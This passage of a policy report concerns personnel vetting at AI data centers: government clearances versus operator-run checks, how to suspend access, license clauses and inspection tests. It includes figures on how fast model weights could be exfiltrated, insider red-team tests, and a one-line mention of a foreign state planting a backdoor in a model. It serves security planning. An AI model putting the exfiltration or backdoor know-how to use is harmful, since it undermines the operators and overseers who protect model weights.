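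Courts may offer some protection. In December 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked the government from enforcing a presidential memorandum that had stripped Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, of his clearance. The judge left agencies free to revoke it through their normal procedures. This was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, and a higher court can reverse it. Litigation can also take months, and a site can't stay shut that long.

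Defenders of government control can point out that an agency sometimes learns from a secret source that an engineer works for a foreign intelligence service, and that it must then act within hours and can't fully explain why without risking the source's life. That justifies suspending one person for a short time, but not everyone with the same employer. A law could require the agency to make a finding about each individual, give a summary of its reasons and defend them within a fixed period before a body whose members hold clearances. Presidential Policy Directive 19, which the Department of Energy (2016) proposed to write into its own clearance rules, is an existing model for handling claims of retaliation. It lets employees who say they lost a clearance for whistleblowing appeal to an inspector general.

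Letting the operator decide who is cleared for most jobs also limits the government's leverage. If only the 20 custodians needed a government decision, a mass suspension would stop work on the weights but not repairs, cooling or security.

### The day access ends

Withdrawing access badly can create the very danger the operator wants to avoid. An administrator who learns at 9 a.m. that the badge has stopped working, but whose remote account works until noon, has three hours to delete things. The steps should run in this order:

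1. The reviewing official writes down the grounds, the evidence and the time, before anyone tells the person.
2. Security staff disable the badge and every account at the same moment. They also end open sessions and stop any AI agents or scheduled jobs running under the person's name.
3. A manager meets the person, collects laptops, phones and keys, and hands over a written notice. It gives the grounds, the pay arrangements, the deadline for a reply and the name of whoever will review the case.
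4. A colleague replaces every shared password and encryption key that the person knew.
5. The operator tells the person's employer, if that is a contractor, and any other site that relies on the same vetting.
6. Investigators preserve the logs and look at what the person copied, changed or approved in recent months.

If the person is one of the 80 administrators and security staff, somebody else has to carry out the second step and then look for hidden accounts. The operator should rehearse this, because the suspended administrator may be the only one who knows where all the accounts are.

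Writing down the grounds before refusing or withdrawing access protects both sides. If a company suspends someone for copying files and later defends the decision by citing an unpaid debt, it will look as if it went searching for an excuse. The record also lets a reviewer see what the official knew at the time.

During a review, the operator should move the suspended person to work that doesn't require privileged access or, if there is none, keep paying them. If six people suspended in a year each earned $200,000, a 60-day review would cost about $33,000 a person, or roughly $200,000 in all. At the 266 days that the software engineer's clearance case took, the cost would be about $146,000 each, which gives the operator a good reason to finish quickly. If the person works for a contractor, the contract should require the operator to keep paying the contractor during the review, and the contractor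 to keep paying the worker. Otherwise the contractor will probably dismiss the worker on the first day, and winning the appeal will not restore the job.

Pay also affects what people are willing to report. In a later case on arbitration, described in BNSK Law's *Revocation of Required Security Clearance Does Not Change Nature of Discharge Dispute*, a worker at the Point Beach nuclear plant told his employer that he faced a drunk-driving charge. The company revoked his access and soon dismissed him. It may have had good grounds, but his colleagues probably noticed that he lost his job after reporting the charge himself.

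## Writing the vetting condition for a facility license

No federal agency licenses AI data centers, so Congress would have to create the license before a regulator could attach a vetting condition to it. The regulator could get some help from existing policy but would find very few rules there to copy.

### What US policy offers AI companies now

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave four officials 120 days to form security partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The four are the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). The partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, as well as threat intelligence and better protection for data centers. The deadline had passed by the end of October, and it is unclear whether any partnership yet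 includes vetting.

An operator can't rely on this offer alone for its vetting program. The agencies don't have to include vetting, and the memorandum works within existing law, so it doesn't give employers access to any records the law now closes to them. The FBI holds the criminal records and much of the domestic counterintelligence information that an operator would want searched, but its director is not one of the four officials. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, which may go further.

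The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), which six companies signed on September 29, does not seem to deal with vetting. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories already follow several of these practices. All four concern how models behave, so a company could meet them without vetting the people who clean its server halls.

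In December the signatories each agreed to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by December 31, and minimum standards for their technical controls by January 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their audits. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and they could add vetting to the agenda. But Amazon and Microsoft, which run many of the largest data centers, did not sign.

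Congress has come closer to a requirement, but only for defense contractors. Gekker and colleagues cite section 1627 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization bill, which covers the physical and cyber security of AI systems that the military buys. The version that became law in December 2025, section 1513, requires the Defense Department to write a security framework that covers insider threats, among other risks. The department must apply the framework through contracts, so it can't apply to a site with only private customers. Senator Jim Banks has also proposed an insider-reporting requirement. A license writer should check whether the final fiscal 2027 act includes it, because operators can follow one reporting duty more easily than two.

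### Three designs and the case for each

The strictest design would require a government clearance for everyone with unescorted access. Gekker and colleagues favor a less strict approach, with clearances, or something close to them, for people in sensitive roles at private AI companies. Beyond screening, they argue that a company with cleared staff can read classified warnings about the foreign services trying to recruit its engineers and can bid for classified contracts. They concede that overly strict personnel rules can slow research, put off talented applicants and leave a company too dependent on a few people.

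The second design is an operator-run program under a federal rule, as at nuclear plants. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, a security researcher at RAND, supports a version in which CISA and DCSA would design the screening for AI staff, with exemptions from employment law where necessary. Nevo cites the NRC as a precedent.

Nevo's reasons for government action also explain why the rule should be compulsory. A company bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in the meantime. A company also falls behind if it spends heavily on security and its rivals don't. Vetting creates the same disadvantage on a small scale, since a site that takes a month to approve a technician has to compete for staff with one that takes a day.

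In the third design, the government decides on the few people who hold weights or keys, the operator decides on everyone else, and the government searches its own records for both groups. It combines Nevo's screening program and faster clearances for key staff with the tailored counterintelligence check that Gekker and colleagues suggest as an alternative to a clearance.

Timing is a reason to clear a small group early. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to switch to its highest level of security within six months of a decision to do so. A contractor's Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, or about eight months, so a company that waited for the decision before applying would miss the target. A company could reasonably clear 20 custodians in advance, but clearing 340 people just in case would be hard to justify.

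Experts disagree about how long the rest will take. Thiergart and colleagues aim for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Gekker and colleagues think companies can reach the next level down in two or three years with their own money, but the top level will take at least five years and need government help. If Gekker and colleagues are right, a license should first require what operators can do themselves, then add the government's part as the law allows.

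These three proposals are less independent than they look, because they come largely from one circle of specialists. Nevo is also a senior author of the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, and the SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from Gekker and two of the agenda's other authors. None of the three documents tests a vetting program.

### The designs at the 600-person site

The comparison below assumes that staff turnover is 20% a year and that operator-run vetting takes 30 days, the nuclear limit on using collected evidence. It also assumes that 50 of the invented site's 60 foreign nationals work in the deep group. These are the 30 visa holders from the export-control example and 20 permanent residents. Five of the 50 are custodians, three on visas and two with permanent residence.

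| | Clearances for all unescorted staff | Operator-run program | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the government decides on | 340 | None | 20 |
| People the operator decides on | 260, all under escort in the halls | 600 | 580 |
| Average wait for a new hire in the deep group | 243 days | 30 days | 243 days for custodians, 30 for others |
| Deep-group posts empty because of vetting | 45 | 6 | 8 |
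| Foreign nationals who lose unescorted access | 50 | None | 5 |
| People the government checks against intelligence files | 340 | None | 340 |
| What Congress would have to authorize, besides the license | Clearances for people with no classified work | FBI record checks | Both of these, and counterintelligence checks for private operators |

If everyone needed a clearance, the site would have 45 posts waiting for new hires and would also lose 50 experienced people on the day the rule took effect. Their replacements would join the same queue. If 50 sites applied at once, the government would receive 17,000 cases under this design and 1,000 under the mixture.

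Even the mixture would leave too few custodians. Losing five would leave 15, and four crews with two pairs each need 16. Congress could ease the shortage by creating a government vetting decision as thorough as a clearance but open to permanent residents. The two permanent residents could then stay, leaving 17 custodians, one more than the crews need. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled what screening should count as equivalent for people who aren't US citizens, so a regulator would have to define it.

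The figure of eight empty posts also depends on the government answering promptly. If the record check took 60 days and nobody could start without it, 13 posts would be empty, so the law should set a deadline for the agencies as well as for the operator. The EU's rule of 10 working days for criminal records from another member state is a reasonable starting point, though a counterintelligence check could take longer.

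An operator-run program would require the least action from Congress and fill jobs fastest, but nobody would check the files most likely to identify a foreign agent.

### Whether private vetting can find a state's agent

Thiergart and colleagues put this first on their list of open questions. They have in mind a state operation with a budget of up to $1 billion, the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, and years to prepare. A service with those resources can give its agent a real degree, several real jobs and a clean credit record.

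A private company can still catch a careless cover story by confirming the degree with the university, meeting the applicant in person and interviewing former colleagues whom the applicant did not suggest. These checks work fairly well against cheap, large-scale schemes, such as North Korea's use of stolen identities.

Operator-run vetting works much less well when the damaging fact is secret. Suppose an applicant for an administrator's job lists a former business partner in Singapore. The operator finds a registered firm, a plausible website and a friendly reference. An intelligence agency may know that the partner recruits engineers for a foreign intelligence service, but the operator might not discover this even if it interviewed twenty more people.

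However, the agency's files help only if they contain useful information about the applicant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten planted agents apply to AI companies, private vetting catches two, and the government has useful information on 30% of the other eight. Checking the files would catch another 2.4 on average, more than doubling the total, but 5.6 agents would still get in. With any plausible figures, searching secret records would be worthwhile but would still miss many agents.

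Skeptics reply that clearances have missed spies too. Cuban intelligence had already recruited Ana Montes when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, yet she passed the agency's vetting, became one of its leading analysts on Cuba and spied for 16 years.

By the FBI's account, a colleague told the agency's security office in 1996 that he suspected her. An official interviewed her, and she admitted nothing. Four years later the official learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, remembered the interview and contacted the bureau. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. A colleague could have reported the same suspicion to a private company, but the company would probably never have heard about the FBI's search.

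Cases like this can't show that private vetting is as good as a clearance. The government has cleared millions of people over several decades, so it has had many more chances to fail, and it doesn't publish how many spies it has turned away. But the failures show that a clearance alone is a poor reason to trust someone with the only copy of a key.

The skeptics' argument is therefore stronger against 340 full clearances than against 340 record checks. An agency can search its files without interviewing a person's neighbors, and the operator can do the interviews and the credit check itself.

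A record check that searched only for the applicant would miss the partner in Singapore, so the operator would also have to submit the names of the applicant's relatives and foreign contacts. Those people have not agreed to be checked, and many of them will be US citizens. Congress would have to decide how long an agency may keep their names and what else it may do with them.

A single search also won't catch someone whom a foreign service recruits three years later. The agency has to keep checking the names for as long as people have access, and the operator needs someone to call when a colleague voices a suspicion. In the Montes case, four years passed between a colleague's warning and the call to the FBI. Nevo proposes clear procedures for AI staff to contact the government about suspicious activity or threats.

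### The clauses

The clauses below combine government record checks with operator-run vetting. A regulator who can't yet get the record checks could leave out the clause requiring them and use the rest as an operator-run program.

| Subject | What the clause should require |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Vetting for everyone with unescorted or privileged access, including remote administrators, contractors' staff and visiting engineers |
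| Job grades | A written grade for each job, the worst damage one person could do in it, and any escort or technical limit that lowers the grade |
| Checks | A named list of checks for each grade, set out in a regulation so that the exceptions in employment law apply |
| Government records | The databases to search, the names to submit, a deadline for the answer and continued checking while access lasts |
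| Decisions | The government decides on custodians; for everyone else, an official who does not report to the managers who need the post filled |
| Foreign nationals | Individual review of contacts and pressure; any citizenship limit stated in the regulation itself |
| Later changes | Staff report arrests, outside work and approaches by foreign officials; supervisors sign a yearly review |
| Suspension | A maximum time for ending all access, and pay while a review is under way |
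| Refusals | Written grounds, a chance to correct mistakes, outside review and a ban on retaliation |
| Records | Original files kept for five years after access ends, and open to inspectors |

The vetting condition should spell out what happens if the government stops answering. A budget dispute can close agencies for weeks, and an official might delay a site's cases for political reasons. If the deadline passes without an answer, the operator should be able to admit a technician or administrator who has passed its own checks, provided that a fully vetted colleague works alongside them. A new custodian should still wait for the government's answer.

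If a government check finds nothing, the applicant may be harmless, or the agencies may simply have no information about them. The clause should therefore forbid the operator from skipping interviews or references because the government found nothing.

The regulator also has to protect the information operators hand over. Gekker and colleagues want the law to state which companies it covers and how the government will protect their confidential information. Vetting files are themselves worth stealing, so the agency should hold as few as possible and delete the files of people who have left once the five years are up.

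Finally, the rule needs a start date for each group, with custodians first and administrators and technicians following over the next year.

### The evidence an inspector should ask for

An operator can write an excellent vetting policy and ignore it, so a US inspector should ask what happened to particular people. The UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021) describes similar reviews of how companies manage staff who hold government vetting, and it calls the continuing care of these staff "more than the completion of annual forms". Reviewers also look at monitoring, disciplinary and welfare procedures, and the company's security culture.

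The inspector should not work for the operator. Thiergart and colleagues let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but admit they don't know how much assurance this provides. Outside auditors also have a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. A regulator could choose the auditor itself and let the operator pay.

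An inspector can check job grades most easily by starting with the door records and the list of privileged accounts, picking the people with the widest access, and then checking their grades. If a contractor's employee with a basic grade has entered a server hall alone, either the grade or the escort log is wrong. Nevo suggests having government teams attack important AI systems every quarter, partly with insiders' credentials. An inspector could run a smaller test by giving a trusted tester a technician's badge and account and seeing how far the tester gets.

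For files, the size of the sample matters a great deal. The inspector should read all 20 custodians' files. Suppose that 5% of the other 320 deep files have a serious fault, such as a reference whom nobody called. The chance of finding at least one faulty file depends on how many the inspector reads:

| Files read, of 320 | Chance of finding at least one faulty file |
|---|---|
| 3 (about 1%, the share at some large airports) | 14% |
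| 20 | 65% |
| 60 | 97% |

The inspector has to choose the files at random and see the original documents. For each file, the inspector should phone a former employer and ask whether anyone has called about that person before.

The inspector should use a live test to measure how long it takes to suspend access. The operator suspends a volunteer from the administration team when the inspector gives the word, and the inspector records when the volunteer's badge, accounts, open sessions and any AI agents running under the volunteer's name stop working. The right time limit depends on how fast data can leave the site. A two-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second, but only 27 minutes at ten. A one-hour limit would therefore be adequate at the lower speed but too long at the higher one. The SL5 draft requires a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth but doesn't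 yet give a number, so a regulator should set the cap and the suspension time together. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying out disks, since neither limit would prevent that.

The operator should produce its own audits of contractors' vetting files, and the inspector should repeat a few of them. The inspector should also ask each contractor directly for a list of people who left in the past year, then compare it with the site's active badges and accounts, much as federal auditors did with airport badges.

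Appeal records show whether the program treats people fairly and whether it ever refuses anyone. The inspector should see the written grounds for each refusal or suspension, the dates, the outcome, and whether the person had recently complained about safety or security. At the refusal rates assumed for the invented site, about seven people a year would be denied access or lose it, and the chance of a year with no cases would be less than one in 1,000. An operator that reports none should have to explain how it handled its most doubtful applicants, and the inspector should ask to see their files.
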